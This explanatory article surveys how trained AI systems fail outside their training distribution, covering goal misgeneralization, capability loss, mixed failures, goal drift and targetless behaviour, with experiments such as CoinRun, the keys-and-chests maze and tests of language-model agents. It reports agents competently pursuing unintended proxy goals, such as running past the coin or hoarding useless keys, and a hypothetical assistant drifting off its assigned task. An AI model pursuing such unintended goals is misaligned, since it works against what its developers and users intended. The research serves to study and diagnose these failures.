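# Mixed and Targetless Failures of AI Systems Outside Their Training Distribution

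## Two ways a trained system can fail in unfamiliar situations

An AI system that works well in training can fail in conditions its training did not include. AI safety researchers usually sort such failures into two kinds: the system loses its skills, or it keeps them and uses them for something its designers did not want. Some failures fit neither description. To describe these, it helps to define a target as an outcome that a system's behaviour steers towards and returns to after a disturbance. In a mixed failure, lost skill and a wrong or unstable target both play a part. In targetless behaviour, no target explains what the system does any better than a fixed habit or plain noise would. Both are easiest to understand by comparison with the two-way division, which is recent and draws on a few well-known experiments.

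### Policies, rewards and training distributions

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment such as a video game and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Training adjusts the agent so that its actions bring in more reward. This produces a policy, a rule that takes in what the agent observes and returns its next action. A language model has a policy in the same sense, with the text so far as the observation and the next word as the action. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, so nobody writes the rule down or can easily work it out by inspecting the finished network.

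The reward stands in for the intended goal, which is what the designers wanted. The training distribution is the range of situations the system trained on and how often each came up. If a delivery robot trained only on dry pavements, its training distribution contains no snow. The first snowfall is a distribution shift, and the robot operates off-distribution in the snow.

Good scores in training are limited evidence of how a system will behave in unfamiliar situations. Many different policies can earn the same reward on the training distribution, and training cannot separate them using situations that never came up. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a theoretical paper, shows that two goals can be indistinguishable from an agent's behaviour in training and still lead to different behaviour outside it. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues,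 2022), which policy emerges depends on the built-in biases of the network and the training method, and partly on chance, such as the random numbers used to initialise the network.

### The coin at the end of the level

The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin, which also ends the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on 100,000 automatically generated levels, too many for it to succeed by memorising routes. In every level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

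They then put the coin in random reachable places. The agent still cleared the obstacles and avoided the enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The reward was correct, since the agent had only ever received it for reaching the coin. But during training, moving right and moving to the coin earned the same reward, and moving right appears to have been easier to learn.

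Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading for the end wall or just moving right, since either would explain the same runs. They made the wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached it, the agent went through and kept moving right. But the agent's critic, a component trained alongside the policy to estimate how much reward lies ahead, gave its highest values to positions beside the wall. So even the textbook example of a system with one clear wrong goal contained two different stand-ins for the coin.

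The agent may not have ignored the coin quite as completely as retellings suggest. A policy that cannot see the coin will still bump into it sometimes, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often such a policy would miss. Their agent missed somewhat less often, so it may have had a weak tendency to move towards the coin. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found that, averaged over ten training runs, the agent scored almost the same whether the coin was visible or invisible. Both groups agree that the remedy is to vary the coin's position during training. In Langosco and colleagues' version, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results.

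By contrast, some agents simply break. Langosco and colleagues counted a CoinRun attempt as a capability failure when the agent died or got stuck, reaching neither the coin nor the end of the level. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that shows both kinds of failure. It must visit coloured spheres in a simulated three-dimensional world, in an order it does not know at the start. In training, a partner often visits the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learns to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they left its view unchanged but gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed this partner smoothly around every obstacle and took repeated penalties, even though it could observe its own past reward.

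The policy was the same both times, so the kind of failure must depend on the new situation as well as the system. A tester who has tried one kind of unfamiliar situation has learned little about how the system will behave in another.

### What counts as pursuing the wrong goal

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by three conditions, all of which must hold in the new setting:

- The model is capable of achieving the intended goal there.
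- Its behaviour does not fit the intended goal.
- Its behaviour does fit some other goal.

A model is "capable" of a task here if it would do the task well after a small amount of tuning, relative to learning the task from scratch. The tuning could be a better prompt or a little extra training. Capability therefore includes skills that the model is not currently using. Shah and colleagues call this definition provisional and say that capability is quite hard to define for neural networks. The coin agent seems to meet the definition, since an agent that can cross a whole level could presumably learn quickly to stop at a coin, though neither group reports having retrained a finished agent to check.

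A model's behaviour fits a goal if we can view it as performing the corresponding task well without any tuning. Goals in this sense are capabilities that the model displays unprompted. The definition concerns only behaviour, so the model need not represent the goal internally or have anything like a desire. Several goals can fit the same behaviour, and in training several usually do. For example, "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" both fit the coin agent's behaviour as long as the coin is at the right-hand end.

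The requirement that some other goal fit the agent's behavior excludes broken agents only if trivial goals are ruled out. Otherwise it would include every agent, because even one stuck at the top of the map perfectly performs the task "stay at the top of the map." Shah and colleagues therefore choose examples in which the model gets close to the best possible score on a non-trivial task, but they do not say how to decide which tasks are trivial.

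Langosco and colleagues define the same failure a little differently. They require low reward and behaviour that a statistical comparison attributes to a goal-seeking agent rather than a fixed mechanism, but they don't require that the agent could have achieved the intended goal. Shah and colleagues add that requirement because, without it, an agent too weak for the real task would count as having the wrong goal, and they would call that a capability failure. The newer definition in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* requires the agent to be robustly capable with respect to some other goal while doing very badly on the intended one, which makes the result "not just a capability failure".

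To test whether a system is pursuing another goal, researchers have to guess that goal and measure it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), a study of training methods meant to prevent the problem, also scored its agents on a proxy goal never used in training. The agents did well on the proxy where they did badly on the real goal, so the researchers concluded that the agents had kept their skills and were pursuing the wrong goal. In one environment, where agents collect keys to open chests, a proxy was hard to define, so the researchers counted the keys an agent was carrying instead. The method depends on the researchers' guess, because a failure that serves none of the goals they measure will look like incompetence.

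### Where the division came from

According to Langosco and colleagues, perhaps the first works to separate the two failures explicitly were *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) and *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019), a short note that grew out of the same project. *2-D Robustness* considers a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. In a new situation, such a system might fail to generalise at all and break, or it might competently achieve a different objective from the one its designers trained it on. Mikulik thought the competent failure was generally more dangerous.

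Mikulik proposed dividing robustness, meaning how well a system keeps working off-distribution, into two quantities, where people usually treat it as one. He described the two as "something like" capabilities and alignment. A system can be robust in one and not in the other, so more robustness is not always good. If a system will pursue an objective other than the intended one in a new situation, its designers may prefer that it become thoroughly confused there.

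Robustness as a single quantity has a clear measure, which is how much a system's performance drops when it moves outside its training distribution. Mikulik acknowledged that he had no comparable measure for either of his two axes and offered the scheme as an intuitive framing.

One reader who commented on the note suggested measuring capability separately by inferring what reward the system seems to be maximising off-distribution, training a new system on that reward, and counting the training steps it needs to catch up. Another asked for an example of failed capability that was not equally a failed objective. One candidate was a robot that plans by searching through possible movements, and does badly by the reward it was given because its search is too weak for a hard problem. But an observer who assumes that the robot plans perfectly can work backwards from its movements to some odd reward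 function that it appears to maximise, and so interpret its incompetence as a strange goal. The commenter who raised this argument thought it went too far, because in practice people can get other evidence by retraining a model slightly, or prompting it differently, to see whether the right behaviour was within reach. That reply relies on much the same notion of capability as the definition of Shah and colleagues, and it preserves the division in cases where somebody runs the extra experiment.

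Mikulik linked his two failures to an earlier pair of terms from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In Christiano's usage, a failure is benign when the system meets something new, cannot handle it and performs badly, perhaps erratically. It is malign when the system continues to behave competently in the service of an unintended goal. Christiano allowed that even benign failures could be catastrophic when the stakes are high enough. He also said that the line between the two was not always crisp. For example, a system might predict what a person wants and then search for the strategy that best satisfies the prediction. A slight error in the prediction would be a benign failure, but it would cause the search to pursue the wrong aim with its full power.

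The two failures are now commonly called capability misgeneralization, in which a policy acts incompetently off-distribution, and goal misgeneralization, in which it competently advances an unintended goal. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) contrast them in these terms in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* and call the distinction informal. They draw it because a developer who mistakes one failure for the other may apply a repair that makes things worse. In a system with two learned parts, one that predicts what each action will lead to and one that scores the predicted results, better predictions should make the system less clumsy in new situations. But if the scoring part has a systematic bias, better predictions also make the system more effective at reaching the wrong result.

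### Three cases that fit neither kind

Even the founding experiments include some episodes of a different sort. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where keys were scarce and only opening chests earned reward, then tested it where keys were plentiful. It went out of its way to gather every key, as the wrong-goal account predicts. The game displays collected keys in a corner of the screen, however, and occasionally these distracted the agent, which spent the rest of the episode trying to collect them. In those episodes the agent still had a target of sorts, but it also failed to distinguish keys from pictures of keys.

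Other failures fit both definitions even less well. An agent that has learned to walk to a red cross might, in a maze with a red ring and a blue cross, set off towards the ring, turn back for the cross, turn again, and still be between them when time runs out. It can still find its way through a maze, but it has reached nothing that could count as the goal it was pursuing. The closest experiment is in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach particular coloured shapes and tested them in mazes with two objects, running 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs. They recorded how often an agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps. The count of episodes where it reached neither doesn't distinguish an agent that hovers between the objects from one that sits in a corner. Most of the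 agents' choices were orderly. A simple ranking of objects predicted which of two an agent would reach more often in about 90% of pairs held back from the fitting, so hovering, if it happened, was probably not typical.

A software assistant might be given the job of making a website load faster. For the first hour it measures loading times and removes whatever is slow. Then it starts tidying the code it has opened, and by evening it is rewriting the documentation, competently, though the loading time hasn't improved since noon. There was no single step at which it dropped one goal and took up another. An observer who saw only the morning would call it a success, but one who saw only the evening would say it was pursuing the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues' definition depends on which goal the behaviour fits in the new setting, and it has no obvious way to handle a case where that goal changes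 over time.

The last case is a language model that, when asked for a bread recipe, writes two sensible steps and then repeats "knead the dough" until it reaches its length limit. When asked again, it writes the whole recipe, so it has the ability, as Shah and colleagues use the word. The repetition fits the goal of writing "knead the dough" as often as possible, just as the stuck agent's behaviour fits the goal of staying where it is, but describing the model this way doesn't help a developer predict what it will do with the next request.

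## What the two definitions leave out, and how to test for a target

The bread recipe fits neither category because the two definitions leave a gap. By the definition of Shah and colleagues, a model shows neither a wrong goal nor a lack of capability if it could do the task, fails to do it, and isn't usefully doing anything else.

Their own upside-down agent may belong in this gap. They class its failure as capability misgeneralization, but an agent that already knows how to get around obstacles might need only brief practice with the inverted picture to recover. They do not report testing this. If the agent did recover quickly, it would have met the literal definition of capable while pursuing no particular goal.

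The definitions also disagree about a system that is too weak for its task. Suppose a delivery robot cannot climb the kerb outside the right house and always drives back to the depot instead. Shah and colleagues would call this a capability failure, while Langosco and colleagues would attribute it to a wrong goal. Each description is partly right, so the robot's failure is mixed.

A goal can also lie between the intended one and the wrong one. Shah and colleagues trained an agent on a grid with apples to collect, monsters that chased it, and shields that destroyed a monster on contact. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for nearly all of that time, so shields were almost always worth having. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting useless shields, along with some apples. Shah and colleagues placed its goal in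 the middle of a spectrum from "shields when there are monsters" to "shields always".

### Three questions to ask of any failure

It is more informative to ask three separate questions about a failure than to choose between two names for it. Which of the skills that the task needs still work in the new situation? Does some target explain the behaviour better than a fixed habit or plain noise would? If so, does that target stay the same from moment to moment, from one situation to another, and when the tester repeats the run? The possible answers separate these types:

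| Skills that survive | Does a target explain the behaviour? | Is the target stable? | Type of failure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most | Yes, an unintended one | Yes | Goal misgeneralization | The coin agent runs past the coin to the end of the level |
| Few or none | No | Does not apply | Capability misgeneralization | A game agent walks into the first enemy and dies |
| Some | Often | Often | Partial competence | The key collector chases pictures of keys |
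| Most | Yes, more than one | No, it switches within a run | Dithering | An agent turns back and forth between a ring and a cross |
| Most | Yes, at first | No, it weakens over a long task | Goal drift | The website assistant ends up rewriting documentation |
| Most, but unused | No | Does not apply | Targetless behaviour | The model repeats "knead the dough" |
| Different ones in different runs | In some runs | No, it changes between runs | Failure that changes from run to run | A model gives a different wrong answer at each attempt |

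One failure can belong in several rows. For example, an agent that misidentifies half the objects in a maze and keeps switching between the others has lost both a skill and a stable target.

Extra training or a better prompt can help show which skills survive, as in the definition of capability above. To find out whether a target is stable, a tester has to repeat the run. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then put it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent chose the gem, and so colour over shape, in 89% of 102 trials, excluding mazes where the only way to the gem led through the line. A tester who saw only one of the other runs would have concluded that the agent was looking for lines.

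### Scoring a goal-seeker against a habit

Deciding whether a system has a target at all is harder, because a habit can look like a goal. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of sums with two unknowns, in which the computer asks the user for each value and then answers. When a new sum had one or three unknowns, the model generalised correctly. When it had none, the model asked redundant questions such as "What's 6?" before answering. Shah and colleagues describe its goal as querying the user at least once, but the fixed rule "start with a question" describes the same behaviour equally well.

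*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) proposed a way to compare such descriptions, and Langosco and colleagues built their definition on it. The method draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that people predict some things from their mechanics and others by treating them as if they had beliefs and desires. Newtonian physics predicts the path of a falling stone more easily than "it wants to reach the ground", which would not explain why the path is a parabola. For a neural network that plays the board game Go, "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of the network's weights. A thermostat is borderline, because "if it is cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

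The method starts from a trajectory, written τ, which is the record of what a system observed and did. An observer lists some possible goals and works out, for each, how probable the trajectory would be if the system were pursuing that goal. The calculation assumes that a goal-seeker takes one of the best available steps with some fixed probability and otherwise errs at random, and it averages over all possible error rates. The observer then does the same for a list of possible habits. In the grid experiments, a habit is a rule that picks the next move from the last move and the kind of square directly ahead, again with random lapses. Each goal g and habit h has a prior weight w, its plausibility before the observer sees any behaviour. Adding up gives two totals, A for agents (goal-seekers) and D for devices (habits):

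A(τ) = Σ w(g) · P(τ | g), summed over all goals g

D(τ) = Σ w(h) · P(τ | h), summed over all habits h

If the observer thinks at the start that agents and devices are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent:

P(agent | τ) = A / (A + D) = 1 / (1 + e^gap), where gap = (−ln A) − (−ln D)

Dividing the numerator and denominator by A gives the second form. The negative log-likelihood, −ln A, measures how badly the goal-seeking description fits, so lower is better. The gap favours habit when it is positive and a goal when it is negative.

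For example, suppose a system takes ten steps on a grid with four directions, and exactly one move at each step is best for reaching a certain square. If it makes the best move every time, a system seeking that square would produce this walk with probability 1/11, averaged over all error rates. If only five of the ten moves are best, the probability falls to about 1 in 670,000. A system choosing every direction at random would produce any given ten-step walk with probability about 1 in 1,050,000, so in the second case the goal explains the walk little better than chance does.

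Orseau and colleagues tried the method on an object moving around a small grid with four coloured balloons as its possible goals. They scored how well habits and goals each explained its moves, with lower scores being better. When the object ran in circles for 25 steps, habits scored 18.0 and goals 37.5. When it followed the walls, habits scored 20.1 and goals 45.6. The rule "turn when there is a wall in front" already predicts the wall-follower's moves, so there is no need to say that it "wants to avoid walls". An object that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as a goal-seeker, with goals scoring 72.0 and habits 83.5, so the method can detect a goal even when the object takes a very inefficient route to it.

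Langosco and colleagues applied the method to four kinds of path on a 20 by 20 grid. They generated the paths with a script, so the results show what the formula does with idealised failures, not how trained networks behave. Ordinary paths led from a random start to a fixed goal. In the wrong-goal paths, the true goal had moved, but the walker still took the shortest route to its old position. Robust paths led to the true goal wherever it was. The capability-failure paths imitated a policy that had memorised a single route. The walker moved at random for 50 steps, but if it crossed the memorised route, it followed that route to the end.

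| Path | −ln A (goal) | −ln D (habit) | Gap | Reported P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.7 | 20.8 | −15.1 | 0.9999 |
| Wrong goal | 14.1 | 30 | −15.9 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 3 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | −20.0 | 0.9999 |

A gap of 3 gives 1/(1 + e³), or about 0.05, a little lower than the reported 0.0674, which corresponds to a gap of about 2.6. Since 72 and 69 look rounded, rounding alone could account for the difference. Averaging over many paths could also account for it, and Langosco and colleagues do not say which it was.

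The method sorts the four paths correctly, but its verdict on the capability failure is much weaker than the others. It rests on a gap of about 3, while the others rest on gaps of 15 or more. Neither description fits that path well. Choosing among four directions at random for 50 steps would score 50 × ln 4, or 69.3, so the habit description did about as well as chance. The same thing happened when Orseau and colleagues scored 100 random steps. Habits scored 141.6 and goals 144.1, so the method gave a probability of 0.92 that the object was a device, although pure chance would have scored better than both, at 138.6. "Device" in this method therefore covers both systems with a firm habit and systems with no pattern at all. A tester can add the score for pure chance as a third candidate to tell them apart.

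The scripted capability failure is also a mixed case. Its walker is lost on most of the grid and competent on one narrow route.

### What the score depends on

Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires A to be greater than D on average, so the boundary is a gap of 0, where the probability is 0.5. A gap of 0.1 gives a probability of 0.475 and a gap of −0.1 gives 0.525, so two nearly identical policies can be classified differently. The underlying quantity is continuous, and other researchers have proposed measuring it as a degree.

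The probability also depends on how long the tester watches. Log-likelihoods add up across steps, so a slight but steady tendency produces a growing gap. If each step favours a goal by 0.1 on average, the probability of "agent" is 0.73 after 10 steps and 0.99995 after 100, even though the system steers no harder in the longer record. The probability measures the strength of the evidence for a target, so a long record of weak steering can give as high a probability as a short record of strong steering.

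The result also depends on the prior weights. An observer who started out thinking agents 20 times as likely as devices would give Langosco and colleagues' capability failure a 0.59 probability of being an agent, and would call it goal-directed. The weights inside each list matter too. Orseau and colleagues show this with an object that heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it, and goes to another. Habits scored 64.5, where lower scores are better. When the goal-seekers on the list had to keep one goal throughout, they scored 92.1, and the calculation overwhelmingly favored habit. When their goals could change, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t, their score dropped to 30.3 and the calculation favored them just as overwhelmingly, although the object's path was the same.

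This prior suits a system that rarely changes its goal. With four goals to choose from, a change around step 50 adds a little over 5 to the goal-seekers' score. Ten such changes would add more than 50, so an agent that kept switching goals for a whole episode could easily be classified as a device, even if each of its short runs was well directed at a goal.

Widening the list of habits to every possible computer program causes a different problem, because the list then includes programs that plan towards goals. The habit description can then never be worse than the goal description by more than a fixed amount. Orseau and colleagues suggest avoiding this with a prior that penalises slow programs. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. They computed the score only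 for the small grid and relied on plausible guesses about goals for the video games.

### Disturbing the system

A tester can also change the situation and see whether the behaviour compensates. The idea predates machine learning. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) called behaviour purposeful when an observer can interpret it as directed at a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation to some other object or event. A torpedo that homes in on a ship meets this definition, but a clock does not, because its orderly movement has no such end point. The paper also tied purpose to negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal controls what the object does next.

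To test for a target, the tester guesses what it is, then moves the starting point or puts an obstacle in the way. A system with a target will change its movements to end up in the same place, whereas a system with a fixed habit will make much the same movements and end up somewhere else. Then the tester moves the suspected target and sees whether the end point moves with it. The permeable wall in the coin game was a test of this kind. The agent kept going once it was through, which counted against the wall as its target. Langosco and colleagues' memorised route shows why the starting point matters, since a policy that has memorised the route looks exactly like a goal-seeker from the usual start.

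The test can miss a target in two ways, and the 1943 paper has an example of each. A snake striking at a frog moves too fast to correct itself, so moving the frog in mid-strike would suggest that the snake had no target. The tester has to intervene while the system can still respond. The other example is a machine that steers towards a moving light but overcorrects, swinging too far one way, then further the other way, and misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare it to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement, who tries to lift a glass of water to his mouth and spills it. The machine and the patient both have a target but lack the skill to reach it, so an observer who counted only arrivals would conclude that they had none.

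Someone must also decide what counts as the same end. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, noted that the 1943 definition depends on the undefined word "correlation". So the tester still needs a good guess about the target before starting the disturbance test.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ran similar tests on GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI. The model moved one square at a time towards a goal on grids written out as text, which were 7 to 15 squares wide with varying amounts of wall. The researchers then reflected the grids, rotated them, transposed them (exchanging rows and columns), or swapped the start with the goal, none of which changes how hard a grid is. They found no statistically significant difference on any measure, as one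 would expect if the model steers towards the goal rather than favouring certain movements. Because they changed the grids before the model started moving, the results are evidence about its behaviour in different situations, and weaker evidence about whether it would recover from a push partway through.

The same model was less consistent when the grid contained a second attractive object. Arghal and colleagues put a key in the grid with no door for it to open. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. In other grids, two equally short routes led to the goal, one with a key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than in matching grids without a key (71.4% against 75.5%). It had a main target that survived rotation and a weaker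 pull towards something that resembled a goal, so "it pursues the goal" and "it pursues the key" are both misleading descriptions.

Their results also show how lost skill can make the test hard to interpret. The model's moves became less accurate as grids grew larger and more cluttered. If it fails to compensate for an obstacle in a large maze, it may have no target, or it may be unable to find the way round. Arghal and colleagues warn that limited ability confounds behavioural measures for this reason. They gave the model a full view of the grid partly because language-model agents, including the leading ones they observed, did poorly with only a partial view and often retraced their steps for no reason.

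### The objection that behaviour cannot reveal a goal

The most serious objection to all of these tests is that no amount of behaviour is enough to identify a goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) made this argument in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* about machines that infer what people want by watching them, but it applies to any policy. They divide a policy into a reward, which is what the system values, and a planner, which turns that reward into actions and contains all the system's skill and biases. An observer sees only the policy that the two produce together.

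Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward, there is a planner that turns that reward into that policy. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the policy. Three observers could explain the coin agent differently and all predict every move correctly. One could say that it values moving right and is good at it. Another could say that it values the coin but has a planner that runs right whenever the coin is somewhere unfamiliar. A third could say that it hates moving right but has a planner that always does the opposite of what it values.

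Collecting more data does not help, because the argument assumes that the observer already knows the policy perfectly. This includes knowing how the system responds to every moved wall and every new starting point, so the objection also applies to the disturbance test.

Choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. They show that, in any reasonable programming language, some absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be. One is the planner that ignores its reward. Another is a system that values doing exactly what it does at each moment and always takes the action it values most. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the policy, and these contain hardly anything else. If a sensible explanation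 exists, its mirror image, with both the reward and the planner reversed, is about equally short. They also conjecture, with qualitative arguments, that sensible explanations of human behaviour are longer than the absurd ones because they must specify all our biases in detail.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs some assumption about what competent behaviour looks like, and cannot get it from the behaviour itself. They call such assumptions normative. The agents-and-devices method makes the normative assumption that goal-seekers usually take a best step and that their mistakes are random. That is reasonable for a clumsy walker but not for a system whose mistakes are systematic. An agent that is looking for red crosses but consistently misreads blue ones as red will seem to have a different goal. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's mistakes are often systematic,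 and there is little reason to expect a network's mistakes in an unfamiliar situation to be random. The assumption is therefore least reliable in mixed failures, where lost skill and an odd target occur together.

In the comments on *2-D Robustness*, one reader raised this result and asked why anyone would distinguish capability from objective if nobody can separate them. The reply was that the result only rules out separating them without further assumptions, and that in practice people have further information. They can often tell another person's incompetence from bad intentions, and they can prompt or fine-tune a model (give it a little extra training), as described earlier. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people make such judgements about each other and often agree on them. They conclude that people share assumptions they did not learn by observation.

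Prompting and fine-tuning provide different kinds of evidence. A language model's policy already covers its response to every possible prompt, so a new prompt only reveals more of the policy, and the theorem allows for that. Fine-tuning changes the network, and how quickly a skill then appears is a fact about the network that its original behaviour does not determine. If the coin agent took many hours to learn the game but learned to stop at coins after a few minutes of further training, most people would conclude that it already had the skill and was using it for something else. That conclusion assumes that skills which appear quickly were already there, but this is a much weaker assumption than that the agent's mistakes are random.

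The network's internal activity gives further evidence of this sort. Arghal and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, on this activity and recovered a rough map of the grid with the approximate positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. A tester can use such a map to check whether a wrong turn made sense given where the map placed the goal. If it did, the mistake was in the map, and the model may have been heading for the right target.

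## Partial competence: some skills carry over and others do not

Partial competence means that, in a new situation, some of the skills a task needs still work and others do not. For example, a model that takes a wrong turn because its map of the grid is wrong has lost the skill of perceiving but may have kept the rest. The system's target may be the intended one or a wrong one. Observers can easily mistake a lost skill for a wrong target, because a lost skill often causes the same error repeatedly, which looks like a preference.

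Most multi-step tasks need at least five skills: perceiving the surroundings, predicting what an action will lead to, planning a sequence of actions, executing the plan, and knowing when to stop. A delivery robot trained on dry pavements might go out in the snow with parcels for number 17 and still have the right target, but lose one of these skills.

| Lost skill | What the robot does | Goal an observer might infer |
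|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | Reads the snowy "17" as "11" and leaves every parcel at number 11 | Deliver to number 11 |
| Predicting | Brakes as if the ground were dry and slides to the bottom of the hill | Reach the bottom of the hill |
| Planning | Considers only its usual routes, which snow has blocked, and goes up and down one street | Patrol the street |
| Executing | Reaches the door, cannot let go of the icy parcel, and takes it home | Keep the parcels |
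| Knowing when to stop | Delivers the parcel, fails to detect it under fresh snow, and keeps ringing the bell | Ring the bell |

Each inferred goal predicts the robot's behaviour while the snow lasts. A tester can check the inference by making up for the skill the robot lacks. If someone wipes the snow off the number plate and the robot then delivers to number 17, it already had the right target.

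### Language-model agents that lose one skill

Engineers who build agents from language models can often make this check, because the plan and its execution are separate. In *Design and Evaluation of LLM Chaining-Based Task Planning* (2026), a language model planned ten tasks for a service robot in a laboratory copy of a robot-competition arena. All ten plans were correct, but the robot fully completed only six of the tasks. In one failure, the robot's software did not recognise an object, and in another it did not identify a person. In a third, small errors in the robot's estimate of its own position added up, so the robot stopped to one side of the right place and carried out the next step from a position the plan did not account for.

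The written plan shows that the robot was not heading for the spot where it stopped in the third failure, although someone who saw only that failure might have thought so. The experiment included only ten tasks, all in one arena, so it cannot show whether unfamiliar surroundings caused the errors.

Agents that use websites can lose execution skill much more severely. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) ruled out poor planning as a cause by giving a language model plans written by people. The model completed only 38.5% of the plans and succeeded at 36.4% of the tasks. Its actions changed nothing on the page 34% of the time, and 10.4% of failures came from repeating the same action more than three times.

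Some versions of this agent could also run a Google search or go straight to a web address, and they often did so when they got stuck. This sometimes got them out of a dead end, but it frequently took them off the task, because the address did not exist or the search led away from the website they were meant to use. An agent that went off task this way probably could not find the right button, though in a log it looks as if it had stopped pursuing the task.

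Stopping is a separate skill in some engineering classifications too. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) has a category for control-flow failures, which covers agents that continue after finishing the task, stop too early, or repeat steps in a loop. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), a test of how well language models plan, counts misreading what the user wants as one of six planning errors. By this standard, an agent that misreads a request and then carries out the wrong task perfectly has made a skill error. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the same run could count as goal misgeneralization.

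### Keys and Chests

The key collector from the founding experiments is a harder case, because it has one network and no written plan. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) adapted the game from an existing maze game in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an early version of the paper by Langosco and colleagues. The maze contains keys and chests. When the agent touches a key, it goes into the agent's inventory. When the agent touches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and one key disappears. The agent earns reward only for opening chests.

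The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. Keys therefore limited the agent's score, and an agent that concentrated on finding them would come across enough chests on the way. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may also have learned to pursue keys because collecting them gives more frequent feedback than opening chests and still correlates with reward in training.

The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so at least half the keys were useless. The agent's detours to collect every key before it opened the last chests reduced its total reward, even when measured as in training. Training discounted each reward by 0.1% per step of delay, so a 100-step detour reduced the value of the remaining chests by about 10%.

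Koch and colleagues describe the agent's goal as collecting as many keys as possible "while sometimes visiting chests". They also report that it scored much lower in the test levels than in training. The scores are weaker evidence than the detours, because the number of chests an agent can open is limited by the number of keys or chests, whichever is smaller, and that limit may have differed between training and test levels.

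In the occasional episodes described earlier, the agent chased the pictures of its collected keys in the corner of the screen and left the remaining chests unopened. This could be a perceptual error, in which the agent's target is the keys in the maze and it mistakes the pictures for more of them. Or the agent may have perceived the pictures correctly but had the wrong target, because training produced a tendency to move towards anything on the screen that looks like a key. Both accounts predict the same movements, and both predict that removing the pictures would end the behaviour.

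These episodes seem to need both the unwanted interest in keys and the confusion about what counts as one, so they are mixed failures. The pictures appear only when the agent is already holding keys, so an agent that was looking for chests would have gone to a chest, even if it mistook the pictures for real keys. An agent that was looking for keys but could tell the pictures from real ones would have finished collecting and gone on to the chests, as this agent normally did.

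The agent did not give up because its network had no memory and received only the current picture of the screen. It could not tell that it had already spent a long time pushing towards the corner without success, so it could not have learned to stop after a number of failed attempts. This probably mattered little in training, because keys were scarce and seldom piled up in the inventory.

Probes, the small classifiers that Arghal and colleagues used to recover a map of the grid, could help separate the two accounts, though Koch and colleagues did not run this test. If the network's internal activity distinguishes inventory keys from maze keys and the agent chases both anyway, the perceptual account looks wrong. If no such distinction exists anywhere in the network, the agent may be unable to tell them apart.

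A key in the inventory is also a target that the agent can never reach. In the doctoral thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao (2025) studied a similar problem in agents that plan by generating possible targets with a learned model. Some of these targets are impossible to reach, either permanently or from the current situation. Most of the agents still pursued them, often erratically. Zhao added a component that learns to estimate whether a target is reachable and rejects those that are not, which significantly improved performance in several kinds of planning agent.

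Judging whether a target is reachable is a skill, but a system that lacks it also chooses the wrong targets. Zhao's repair therefore changed both what the agents could do and what they tried to do. The comparison with the key collector is loose, because that agent had no separate step for proposing targets.

### A planner with two faults

Some systems do have separate parts for predicting and for valuing, and in these it is clearer what a mixed failure consists of. The planner that Ngo and colleagues used to show why a repair can backfire is one of these. It has two learned models:

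- The transition model, p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), predicts the next state s from the previous state and the action a.
- The reward model, p(rₜ | sₜ), predicts the reward r that the agent will receive in a state.

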